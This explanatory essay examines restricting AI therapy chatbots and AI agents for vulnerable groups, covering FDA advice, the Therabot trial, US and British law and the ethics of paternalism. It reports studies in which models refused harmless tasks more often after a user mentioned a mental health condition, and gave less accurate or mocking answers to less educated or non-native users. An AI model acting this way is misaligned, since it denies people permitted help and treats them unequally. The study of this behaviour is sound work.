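The committee was more comfortable with software treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It considered diagnosis especially hard because the software would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, "tasks current AI systems cannot reliably perform". AI has since improved at part of this. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fully recognised the danger in every simulated conversation about a suicide plan. But a chatbot still can't rule out some other illnesses, such as thyroid disorders, without a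 blood test.

For the prescription version, the committee wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient thoroughly before prescribing, including checking for drug use and physical illnesses that can cause psychiatric symptoms. The patient and clinician should also agree in advance what to do if the symptoms get worse. Members suggested a one-tap button to connect the patient to further help, and a way for the clinician to see how the patient was using the chatbot.

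The label should state who may prescribe the chatbot, which patients it is for, where to get help in a crisis and that it is not a human therapist. It should warn against overuse. But the FDA's hypothetical patient had rejected his clinician's advice several times. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told the committee that patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. Committee member Tom Maddox doubted that reminders could stop people trusting a machine too much, and suggested that regulators might need to limit what the machine is allowed to do.

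For children and adolescents, the committee wanted separate designs for each age group, limits on use and continuous oversight by a clinician. It was strongly uncomfortable with a version that young people could use without a clinician. It also recognised that a chatbot could teach coping skills to a teenager whose parents oppose treatment. The committee's own safeguards may involve the family, which would make that teenager hard to help.

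Some members worried that poorer patients would end up with chatbots while other patients saw human therapists. This is a good reason to be careful about arguing for AI therapy on the grounds that it improves access. A rural clinic with one psychologist gives patients more care if it adds a chatbot, but they may be worse off if it then lets the psychologist go.

### What the FDA has done since

The committee only gives advice, and the FDA hasn't turned that advice into rules. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes its own replies. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the discussion paper, including some on AI agents.

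The FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. The first measure resembles the autonomy levels used for shopping or banking agents. The second could account for vulnerability, because a mistaken remark about medication is more dangerous to a patient who is hoarding pills. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

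The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This might be reasonable for an app that helps people with mild insomnia. With suicidal patients, the first sign of a fault could be a death, so the company should resolve more of the uncertainty in supervised trials before selling the device.

The FDA's comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

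The FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO for digital health devices, including some for depression and anxiety. These devices must accompany outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026). The FDA also plans guidance on the evidence for digital mental health treatments but has set no date for it. Moen reports that by late September the agency had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

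### The Therabot trial

Researchers already restrict who can use AI therapy when they test it. In March 2025, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in *NEJM AI* the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. They had built the chatbot, Therabot, and trained it on conversations written by experts and based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

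The trial recruited 210 American adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. For participants with depression, the researchers measured symptoms on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where a higher score means worse symptoms.

| Time since the start | Average fall with Therabot | Average fall on the waiting list | Difference |
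|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |

Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. These are large effects for a month's use, but comparing Therabot with a waiting list probably overstates its benefit. People on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, whereas people with a new chatbot may improve partly because they expect to. The FDA's advisers thought waiting lists may not be ideal for trials like this and supported more robust comparisons.

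The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. This was a sensible precaution with an untested treatment, but it means the trial can't show whether Therabot would help or harm them. Health services can't infer this from the average result, because Therabot's behaviour may affect these patients differently. For example, encouraging patients to take on more activities is a standard part of treating depression but could make a manic episode worse.

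Even the participants had more protection than an ordinary user gets. A classifier screened for signs of crisis and offered ways to get help. According to the FDA, Jacobson told its committee that staff also reviewed every message and assessed the danger themselves when necessary. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply from Therabot.

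That is about 14 safety interventions for every 100 people given the chatbot, after the researchers had excluded those in the most obvious danger. A service with 100,000 similar users would need roughly 14,000 interventions over the same period. A company that copied the chatbot without the staff would be offering a treatment this trial did not test.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. If Therabot seriously harmed one user in 200, there would be a 59% chance that none of the 106 participants experienced it. Researchers could learn more about higher-risk patients by adding them to trials gradually, perhaps starting with people who have had suicidal thoughts and see a clinician every week. The FDA's advisers favoured such stepwise testing and wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible.

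### Bans for everyone and exclusions for some

Illinois, by contrast, bans anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban is part of its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

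This restriction on everyone protects people whom screening would miss, such as a man who hides his suicidal thoughts. It also stops a woman with mild anxiety from using an AI therapist that might help her during a four-month wait for a human one. Slingshot AI withdrew its chatbot Ash from Illinois, but the law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. People there can still get advice about panic attacks from many other sources, probably including general chatbots.

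Other states passed milder rules in 2025 that also apply to every user. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits advertising and the sale of users' health information.

Utah has been more willing to experiment with AI prescribing, using targeted exclusions. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which the company Doctronic lets AI renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for attention deficit disorder. Excluding drugs is simple because the system only has to check the prescription. The exclusion also stops the AI from renewing the most easily abused medicines for anyone, including people with unrecorded addictions.

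A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs and sets conditions on the patient as well as the drug. It accepts people in a stable condition who are renewing one of a short list of lower-risk medicines, such as the antidepressant sertraline. It excludes anyone whose medicine or dose has changed recently, or who has been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Both facts may be in the medical record, so the service may not need to guess a patient's state from a conversation. An excluded patient can still ask a doctor for a renewal, so a mistaken exclusion usually does little harm. It becomes dangerous if the patient can't reach a doctor before the tablets run out, because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse.

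Age limits are easier to state than clinical exclusions, but they match the risk less closely. Anthropic's minimum age of 18 applies even to someone who only wants to know how long a cold lasts, while OpenAI lets some American teenagers use ChatGPT's Health feature. The FDA's hypothetical chatbot was for people aged 22 and over, so a 20-year-old with depression counts as an adult in the Claude app but as a young patient in the committee's discussion. Depression does not suddenly change at 18 or 22, so a service that can ask about symptoms and past treatment should usually give the answers more weight than a few years' difference in age.

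### The duty not to discriminate

A hospital that withholds an AI tool from some patients also has to comply with civil rights law. A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars health providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use patient care decision support tools. These tools include any method that supports clinical decisions, from a paper checklist to an AI model. The rule applies to most American hospitals because they treat patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes.

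Since May 2025, these organisations have also had two continuing duties:

- They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use information that measures one of the protected characteristics.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The rule doesn't ban using age or disability in a decision. For example, a tool that estimates the risk of a fall would be worse without the patient's age. Compliance depends on how the hospital uses the information and how that use affects patients.

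Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers questions about symptoms within a minute but refers everyone with schizophrenia to a nurse, who rings back after six hours. The referral may be meant to protect these patients from a chatbot that could encourage delusions, but it also makes a man with schizophrenia who reports chest pain wait six hours for advice that other patients get within a minute. Federal disability rules let providers set safety requirements if these reflect actual risks and not generalisations about disabled people. The hospital could defend referring conversations about hearing voices or being persecuted much more easily than referring conversations on every subject. It should also ensure that nurses respond as quickly as the assistant.

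A hospital can also discriminate by failing to protect some patients. If a crisis classifier works well in English but misses suicidal messages in Spanish, the hospital gives less protection to patients who write in Spanish. The duty to look for risky tools may not clearly apply, since the classifier uses only the message and doesn't record national origin. The general ban on discrimination still applies, so the hospital should test the classifier in every language its patients use.

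A chatbot company that receives no federal money isn't covered when it serves the public directly. But a hospital that gives its patients the same chatbot to support decisions about their care is responsible for how it uses the chatbot.

### A patient with a past suicide attempt

Daniel, an invented patient, is 41 and has depression. He attempted suicide six years ago. He asks his clinic's AI service for therapy because he finds typing easier than talking. His state allows AI therapy, and the clinic receives federal money.

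The service should ask about suicide directly before it offers any treatment. The Columbia screener, a short questionnaire that many American hospitals use, covers thoughts of suicide, a method, an intention to act, a plan and past attempts. If Daniel has no current thoughts of suicide, an attempt six years ago puts him at moderate risk. An attempt in the past three months would put him at high risk.

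A past suicide attempt is one of the strongest warning signs for suicide, though most people who survive an attempt don't later die by suicide. Automatically turning Daniel away would therefore treat a serious reason for caution as proof of danger, and he might hide the attempt next time. Accepting him for therapy with AI alone would also be hard to justify. The Therabot trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, so it might have admitted him if he had none, but its staff would have read everything he wrote.

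The clinic could let the AI book appointments, keep a mood diary and practise exercises that a clinician has chosen. It should hold back open-ended therapy until a clinician has assessed him and agreed how to supervise it. The clinic could also better defend itself against a complaint of discrimination, because it would have limited one function in response to his actual risk and offered him another way to get treatment.

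**Handover.** Giving Daniel a telephone number leaves him to arrange help himself, and he has already said that he finds talking difficult. The service should offer him a time with a named clinician, by text chat if possible, and ask whether it may pass on his answers so that he doesn't have to describe the attempt again. If he says he has collected pills and plans to take them tonight, a person needs to join the conversation immediately, and the AI should keep talking to Daniel until that person replies. Unlike a general chatbot, a clinic probably has his address if it needs to send an ambulance.

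If no person is available, perhaps because it is two in the morning and nobody is answering the clinic's line, the AI should tell Daniel this plainly and offer the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which Americans can call or text at any hour. It can go through the safety plan he made with his clinician, ask whether someone can stay with him, and encourage him to put the pills out of reach. These steps are meant to get him through the night and don't require the AI to treat his depression. If he is about to act and won't contact anyone, the clinic needs a way to alert emergency services without his agreement, and it should have told him about this when he signed up.

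The clinic should make sure in advance that it has enough staff. One member of the FDA's committee asked how regulators could stop companies from promising human oversight and then hiring almost nobody to provide it. Chase Chick, whose company's licensed counsellors step in when a chat raises concern, answered that the rules should require enough professionals for the number of users. A clinic that can't cover nights could let higher-risk patients use the AI's treatment functions only during staffed hours, and keep crisis support on all the time.

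A long wait for the first appointment is harder to solve, because withholding AI therapy may leave Daniel with no therapy at all if no clinician can see him for seven weeks. The clinic could offer him the mood diary and a few fixed exercises, with a ten-minute call from a nurse each week. The calls would take 70 minutes of staff time over the wait, and the nurse could bring the appointment forward if he got worse.

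## Is it unfair or paternalistic to withhold AI from a group?

Withholding AI therapy from Daniel may protect him from a chatbot's mistakes, but it also leaves him with less help than a patient who has never attempted suicide. He could object that the rule is unfair, because it treats him worse than other patients without a good enough reason, or that it is paternalistic, because it overrides his choice for his own good. Both objections are strong against rules that bar adults from a whole service because of their group membership, but much weaker against a temporary limit on one function and against most limits on young children.

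### Who loses from a group rule

Even if a rule is right about a group on average, it also restricts members who were never at risk. If a broker bars customers over 75 from using its trading agent, a 78-year-old retired actuary who checks every trade loses access, as does a man who has forgotten that he owns shares.

All rules generalise, though. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended many generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), partly because people who judge each case individually bring their own errors and prejudices. An examiner who let fourteen-year-olds argue for a driving licence might well choose the most confident over the most careful. A generalisation is harder to excuse when a quick individual check would work better, such as the broker asking the actuary to explain what the agent may do with her money.

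Age rules arguably also treat people equally over a whole life, since every adult was once under 18 and had to wait. This argument is weaker for restricting older people's use of AI. Someone who is 78 in 2026 would lose access to trading agents without having had the chance to use one at 40. The argument doesn't work at all for disability, because a lasting disability isn't a stage that everyone passes through.

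A group rule can also deny help to the people who need it most. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) argues that children, older people and people with mental health problems could benefit greatly from AI that responds to emotion, but are also at greater risk of manipulation. Often the same circumstance creates both the need and the risk. A man with a muscle disease may depend on an agent to order his food because he can't use a mouse, and for the same reason he would struggle to cancel a wrong order. A gay sixteen-year-old who trusts nobody in his town may have only a chatbot to ask about coming out, and having no one else to ask makes him more likely to become dependent on it.

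An investor who loses access to an AI adviser can pay for a human one, but a woman with £3,000 of debt probably can't. This is one reason to take the Mills Review's warning about exclusion seriously.

Taking a function away can also do harm. Chavan and colleagues note that Replika users reported grief and a sense of betrayal after the company altered or removed features such as erotic roleplay. Losses like these are hard to count. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots refusing people who sought mental health support, found only 18 directly relevant news articles and posts among 2,791 search results. Refusals could still be common, because most people who give up on a chatbot don't write about it.

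### Unequal answers without a rule

A company can also treat groups unequally without meaning to, because a language model may behave differently when given information about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, which are now more than two years old. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both.

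Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when a biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. In one reply, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

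AI wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that these may have exaggerated stereotypes. Few real users introduce themselves this way. Later studies using newer models and other methods also find unequal treatment, although the differences are often small.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models without telling them anything about the user. The researchers took real Chinese requests for help with writing, had an AI model translate them into English at different levels of fluency, and gave the models 5,000 of the translations. Fluency had several parts, such as vocabulary and organisation, each scored from 1 to 4. An extra point on one part raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but a badly organised request tended to get a badly organised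 reply. Someone who asks for help with a letter because her English is weak may therefore get a weaker letter. She is worse off even though the cause may be an unclear request rather than prejudice.

A person's voice can reveal that they aren't a native speaker, even when their words don't. *RedVox* (2026) found that six of eight speech models gave non-native English speakers worse replies, on a scale from safe to unsafe or unfair, though the difference was negligible for most of the models.

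The results for agents are more worrying. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents harmless versions of 176 tasks from a safety test. Some runs began with a short profile of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and travel. Others began with the same profile, followed by "I have a mental health condition." The table shows how often three of the models refused the harmless tasks.

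| Model | No profile | Ordinary profile | Profile with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Opus refused 14 more tasks because of that one-sentence disclosure. But an ordinary profile also made the models more cautious, and the disclosure's added effect was modest and not always statistically reliable. The tasks were counterparts of harmful ones, so agents would probably refuse everyday errands less often. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

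*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Stating the trait outright produced larger differences between groups than subtler signals did, and the choice of signal could change which group appeared to be treated worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Yildirim both stated the trait outright, so real users may experience smaller differences than those studies found.

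If an agent refuses more tasks because a user has mentioned depression, it in effect imposes a targeted restriction that nobody chose or announced and that the user cannot appeal. Companies should therefore be wary of telling a model that a user is vulnerable as a way to protect that user. Kempermann and colleagues found that a few facts about a user can make answers somewhat safer, but the same facts might also lead an agent to refuse to book a train. Limiting payments in the software outside the model is more predictable, because it doesn't affect the train booking.

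### Age and disability in British law

The Equality Act 2010 protects people from age discrimination in services only once they turn 18. A sixteen-year-old can't use it to complain that ChatGPT gives her the teenage version, but she could use it if a company treated her worse because of a disability.

A company can usually justify a rule that treats adults differently by age if it shows that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud. To decide whether the rule is proportionate, a court looks at whether it helps achieve the aim, whether a milder rule would be enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the people it affects.

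The Act is stricter about disability. A company that refuses to serve someone because he has bipolar disorder discriminates directly, and good intentions are no defence. This also applies if the company wrongly believes he has it, as could happen when a classifier makes a mistake. But if the company acts on something that results from the disability, such as a burst of manic spending, it can try to justify its response as proportionate.

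To count as a disability, a condition must have a substantial effect that has lasted, or is likely to last, at least 12 months. Recurring conditions such as bipolar disorder can qualify, but a single crisis that passes in a few weeks usually doesn't. The law therefore offers the least protection to people in a passing crisis, the people crisis classifiers are designed to find.

A rule that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts one group at a disadvantage. The *Draft Code of Practice for services, public functions and associations* (2026) from the EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, gives the example of a gym that admits only people who can do 30 press-ups. A 70-year-old man shows that few people his age can do this, so the gym has to justify the rule. A bank that required customers to pass a timed quiz before using its AI agent might face a similar complaint. The Code came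 into force on 5 August 2026, according to *Code of Practice for Services, Public Functions and Associations* (2026), a notice from the British disability group VODG. The Code isn't law itself, but courts must consider it where relevant.

Companies must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. This duty, set out in Eduverse's *Reasonable adjustments, services and schools*, applies when a company's rule puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, and it can extend to assistive technology. For example, a bank that blocks all outside AI agents for security may need to make an exception for a blind customer who can't manage the app without an agent, or provide a safe agent of its own.

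The Act's schedule on *Services and public functions* gives financial services a broad exception for age, so a bank or broker doesn't have to justify treating adults differently by age. If it uses age to assess a customer's risk, the information must be relevant and come from a source it is reasonable to rely on. *Equality Act 2010 and age discrimination* (2012), a government guide, confirms that firms may set maximum ages for their products. The charity Age UK attacked the exception when it took effect, according to Solicitors Journal's *Ban on age discrimination in goods and services comes into force* (2012).

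The exception doesn't cover disability discrimination or harassment. In another of the EHRC's examples, a woman in her 70s tells her credit card company that somebody may have cloned her card. The company replies that she is probably just being "forgetful" and should contact it through a younger relative, which is likely to be harassment. So although a bank may be allowed to refuse her an AI agent because of her age, it isn't allowed to humiliate her when she asks for one.

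### Age and disability in American law

The United States has no general federal ban on age discrimination by businesses that serve the public. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 applies only to programmes that receive federal money. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders consider age in a statistically sound scoring system, but the system can't count being 62 or over against an applicant. Some state laws go further. In 2018 a California appeals court allowed a man to sue the dating app Tinder under the state's civil rights law for charging users aged 30 and over more for its premium service.

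Disabled users have stronger rights. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars businesses open to the public from using criteria that screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are necessary to provide the service. Businesses must also make reasonable changes to their policies, unless this would fundamentally alter the service. Courts disagree about whether this part of the law covers companies that operate only online, so it may not protect someone using a chatbot.

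The ADA lets a business exclude a person who is a direct threat to others, but this defence doesn't mention danger to the person himself. If a company turned off an agent for a man with schizophrenia for his own good, it would have to rely on the separate rule about safety requirements. It would need to show that the agent endangers people in his situation, and a diagnosis alone would be weak evidence of that.

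### When a choice is the person's own

A fair rule can still be paternalistic. If a country banned every adult from using a trading agent, an actuary couldn't complain that it treated her worse than anyone else, but she could complain that the risk was hers to take.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. People usually know their own circumstances and wishes better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere often get it wrong. An AI company with months of a customer's messages knows more about her than officials in Mill's time knew about their neighbours, but it may still not know how much she enjoys trading or what loss she can comfortably bear.

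Mill wrote mainly about law and social pressure. A company that declines to offer an agent doesn't force anyone to do anything, and its customers can often go elsewhere. This defense of the company is weaker when the law requires every company to impose the limit, or when a disabled customer can use only one company's product.

Mill also allowed exceptions. His principle didn't cover children, and he would let a passer-by seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger was uncertain, Mill thought the passer-by should warn the man and let him decide, unless he was a child, delirious or too agitated to think properly. A customer in a manic episode who tells his AI agent to put everything into one company is like the man too agitated to think properly, but a widow who hears the risks and still spends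 her insurance payout on a boat is like the man who crosses after a warning.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes with a choice that isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is confused, misinformed or under pressure. It also includes interfering for long enough to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that is informed and voluntary. Feinberg accepted the first and rejected the second. Holding a manic customer's order until the next day is soft paternalism. Banning him permanently, even after he has recovered and explained the risks correctly, is hard paternalism.

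Choices can be more or less voluntary, so a company could call any foolish decision involuntary. Feinberg wanted stronger evidence of a voluntary choice when the possible harm was greater or harder to undo. This is sensible for an AI agent, since a £10 order that a customer can return needs less checking than a pension transfer. But the standard shouldn't be so high that only cautious customers can meet it.

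Limits that people set in advance avoid much of the problem. If a man with bipolar disorder asks his bank, while well, to hold large orders during an episode, the bank is following his own instructions. If he objects during the episode, the bank has to choose between his earlier and later wishes. It has good reason to follow the earlier ones if he chose the hold freely, named the signs that should trigger it and gave it an end date. If he is well and has changed his mind, waiting a few days to remove the hold does him little harm.

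### Rules that cost other people little

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), a group of economists and lawyers, proposed a compromise in *Regulation for Conservatives*. A rule is an example of "asymmetric paternalism" if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. They would adopt a rule when

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* − *I* + *ΔΠ* > 0,

where *p* is the share of people who make the mistake, *B* is the benefit to each of them, *C* is the cost to each other person, *I* is the cost of putting the rule in place and *ΔΠ* is the change in companies' profits. The first two terms are the same comparison of gains and losses as in the earlier decision rule for restricting users.

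Suppose a one-day delay on unusual trades saves £200 for each of the 3% of customers who would otherwise make a serious mistake, and costs everyone else 50p. The average gain is about £5.50 per customer, before counting the last two terms. Banning the agent might save the same £200 but cost everyone else £10, an average loss of £3.70. The group is equally vulnerable in both cases, so its vulnerability alone can't justify the ban.

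Camerer and colleagues were writing about measures such as default settings, clearer information and cooling-off periods. These usually apply to everyone, so their argument supports a delay for every customer more than a ban for some.

But the formula depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. A man who loses £300 a year on risky trades may consider it money well spent, as another man might consider £300 spent on football tickets. The harm of feeling watched or patronised is also hard to express in pounds. A company that leaves out this harm and the man's enjoyment of trading will underestimate the harm of paternalism.

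### How protection can do harm

In his 1972 essay on the "dignity of risk", Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, argued that overprotection denies people the ordinary risks through which others learn and live a full life. A young woman with Down's syndrome who uses an agent to order her own groceries will sometimes get the wrong thing. If her carers turn the agent off after the first mistake, she won't learn to check the order.

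People learn very little from some risks, however. A customer who loses £40,000 to a fraudster may have no savings left to manage more carefully, so leaving him unrestricted can also reduce his freedom. Companies aren't neutral, because they may earn money when people take risks with their products. Perske's argument is strongest for small, reversible mistakes, and a weekly spending limit can leave room for these.

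The bioethicist Florencia Luna questioned the idea of vulnerable groups in a 2009 paper, *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability*. She described vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove, not a label for everyone in a category. A recently widowed woman may have one layer from her grief, another from having just received a large sum of money, and a third from having nobody to consult. A free appointment with an adviser could remove the third layer, while barring widows from using an AI agent would remove none of them.

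Layers describe people better than labels do, but they require more information. A company needs only a date of birth to apply an age limit, but to identify the widow's layers it would have to know about her grief, money and friendships. This is another reason to ask people what help they want before trying to infer it.

In *Vulnerability* (2014), a collection of essays on ethics, Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish three kinds of vulnerability. Some comes from having a human body and human needs, and some from a person's situation. The third kind, which they call pathogenic, can come from abuse or injustice, but also from a policy that was supposed to help. For example, if a bank stops an elderly man from using its agent, he may give his card and PIN to a neighbour. This protects him from the agent's mistakes but lets the neighbour empty his account.

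Removing the restriction could also leave him dependent on somebody else, if a fraudster takes his savings and he has to move in with his son. The bank should therefore compare the likely outcomes with and without the limit, rather than assume the cautious option is harmless.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) turns part of this argument into law. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity, meaning the power to hold rights and make binding decisions, on an equal basis with others. It also covers their right to control their own financial affairs. States must give them the support they need to use this capacity. Any safeguards must respect the person's will and preferences, suit their circumstances, last as short a time as possible and be independently reviewed at regular intervals.

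In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities called on states to replace decisions made on a disabled person's behalf with support for the person's own decisions. English law still lets others act in the best interests of someone who lacks mental capacity. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention, but the United States has only signed it. The convention binds governments, not AI companies, but a government that required banks to bar people with dementia from using agents would have trouble reconciling the rule with Article 12.

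A person in severe psychosis may be unable to form a clear decision for others to support. The committee would then rely on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Instructions the person gave while well are good evidence of these, so limits the person set in advance fit Article 12 much better than limits a company imposes because of a diagnosis.

### Children and teenagers

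The case for restricting children is stronger than the case for restricting adults. A ten-year-old has less experience to help her judge a chatbot's promises, and her parents already have the authority to decide many things for her. The restriction will also end on a known date. Neither Mill nor Feinberg would require a company to treat her consent like an adult's.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) treats people under 18 differently as they mature. It says parents should guide children in a way that fits their "evolving capacities", and children who can form their own views have a right to express them on matters affecting them. Adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. The convention also gives children rights to information and to protection from harmful material. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it.

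In 2019, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues published tests of more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They found that the ability to reason in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16, while self-control and resistance to risk-taking kept developing after 18. A service could therefore let a sixteen-year-old use an agent to research universities or write code, but limit romantic roleplay and borrowing to adults.

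An age limit of 18 for every function is simpler than adding functions gradually, and it protects some immature seventeen-year-olds. But it gives a seventeen-year-old no more freedom than a ten-year-old, and then removes every limit at 18. Adding functions gradually would prepare teenagers better, although the company would have to estimate ages more precisely. A parent's confirmation that a child is 16 could remove some of this difficulty.

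Requiring parental approval may fail the teenagers who most need help. A gay sixteen-year-old, for example, may be afraid to ask his parents to approve a chatbot. Restricting what the chatbot does would serve him better than restricting his access to it. It could answer his questions and tell him about a youth helpline without playing the role of a boyfriend. Teenagers like him also deserve a say in the rules, so companies could test proposed restrictions with a range of teenagers, including some who are isolated or disabled, and explain which objections they accepted.

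The company should presume that an adult can decide for herself, and it needs evidence about her particular situation before it overrides her decision.

### A five-part test

A restriction on a group should meet five conditions:

1. **Real risk.** There is evidence that the function causes serious harm to people in the group, beyond a stereotype or a single alarming case.
2. **Reliable identification.** The company can find the people at risk without restricting too many others or missing most of those it wants to protect.
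3. **Least restrictive means.** No milder measure, such as a warning, a delay or a lower limit, would protect people nearly as well.
4. **A say for those affected.** Members of the group help to design the rule, and each person can explain their own circumstances.
5. **An exit.** The restriction ends when the reason for it ends, and people can challenge it before then.

These conditions resemble the limits that Ding and colleagues propose for an AI agent that supports a person over time. The agent would have to respect the person's consent and control, allow for its own uncertainty and prefer help that can be undone. Ding and colleagues also want tests of whether its help preserves the person's ability to choose.

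Barring people over 75 from using trading agents responds to a real risk, because memory problems become more common with age. The Alzheimer's Society estimates that about one in six people over 80 in the UK has dementia. But most people that age don't have it, and younger adults make mistakes too. In a 2009 study of American borrowers, the economists Agarwal, Driscoll, Gabaix and Laibson found that people made the fewest costly mistakes at about 53. A broker would still need evidence of how often trading agents harm older customers, which these findings don't provide.

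The broker can easily identify a 76-year-old, but it can't tell from her age whether she understands the agent. The rule would restrict the actuary and miss a man of 62 with early dementia. The broker could use milder measures, such as capping the amount in the agent's account, asking the customer to explain the arrangement in her own words, or delaying any trade that would put most of her savings into one share.

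Older customers could help choose between these measures, but the rule fails the last condition however the broker designs it, because a restriction on everyone over 75 lasts for the rest of their lives. If customers could regain the agent by showing that they understood it, the broker might as well check the understanding of customers of every age from the start.

A British broker might still be able to impose the rule lawfully, because of the exception for financial services, but that wouldn't make the rule fair. If the broker based the rule on risk, it would need relevant and reliable information about age. It would also have to consider disabled customers and its obligations under the Consumer Duty.

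**Offering every customer a limit they can set themselves** is a much better rule. A customer might stop her agent from spending more than £200 a week, buying shares at night or borrowing money. The broker doesn't have to identify members of any group, and needs less evidence of risk because customers choose the restriction. The restriction is mild, and customers can set it to suit circumstances that the broker knows nothing about. They should be able to tighten a limit immediately but have to wait a few days to loosen it.

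A broker could still hide the setting in a menu or describe it in language that a customer with a learning disability can't follow. The broker should offer the choice when a customer first turns the agent on, in plain wording tested with disabled and older people. A relative or support worker could help a customer understand the choice without making it for her.

Like other opt-in protections, this one misses people who don't recognise the danger, so the broker will sometimes need to act without being asked. If an agent is told to sell everything and send the money to a new account, the broker could hold the transfer for a day and ring the customer, whatever their age.

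## Does restricting only the people at risk reduce harm?

There is some evidence that short holds on unusual brokerage transfers, such as a one-day hold, prevent losses, but much less evidence about restrictions on AI services. No published study appears to have measured whether restricting an AI service for particular users reduced harm to them. The direct evidence covers how chatbots answer test questions, whether safeguards work when testers try them, and what people write online after losing an AI companion. More data is available on older restrictions on pornography, games, gambling and medicines. Several of these reduced use of what they restricted, but many people found another way to get it, and researchers seldom measured harm.

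### What would count as evidence

A good study would compare harm among people a company restricted with harm among similar people it did not restrict, and examine what the restricted people did instead.

Suppose a companion app bans minors, and over the next year the share of its former teenage users who harm themselves falls from 4% to 3%. If the share also falls from 4% to 3.2% among teenagers on a similar app that changed nothing, most of the improvement would have happened anyway, and only 0.2 percentage points can be attributed to the ban. The average may also hide opposite effects, since some teenagers may have given up companions and felt better while others moved to an app with no crisis safeguards and got worse.

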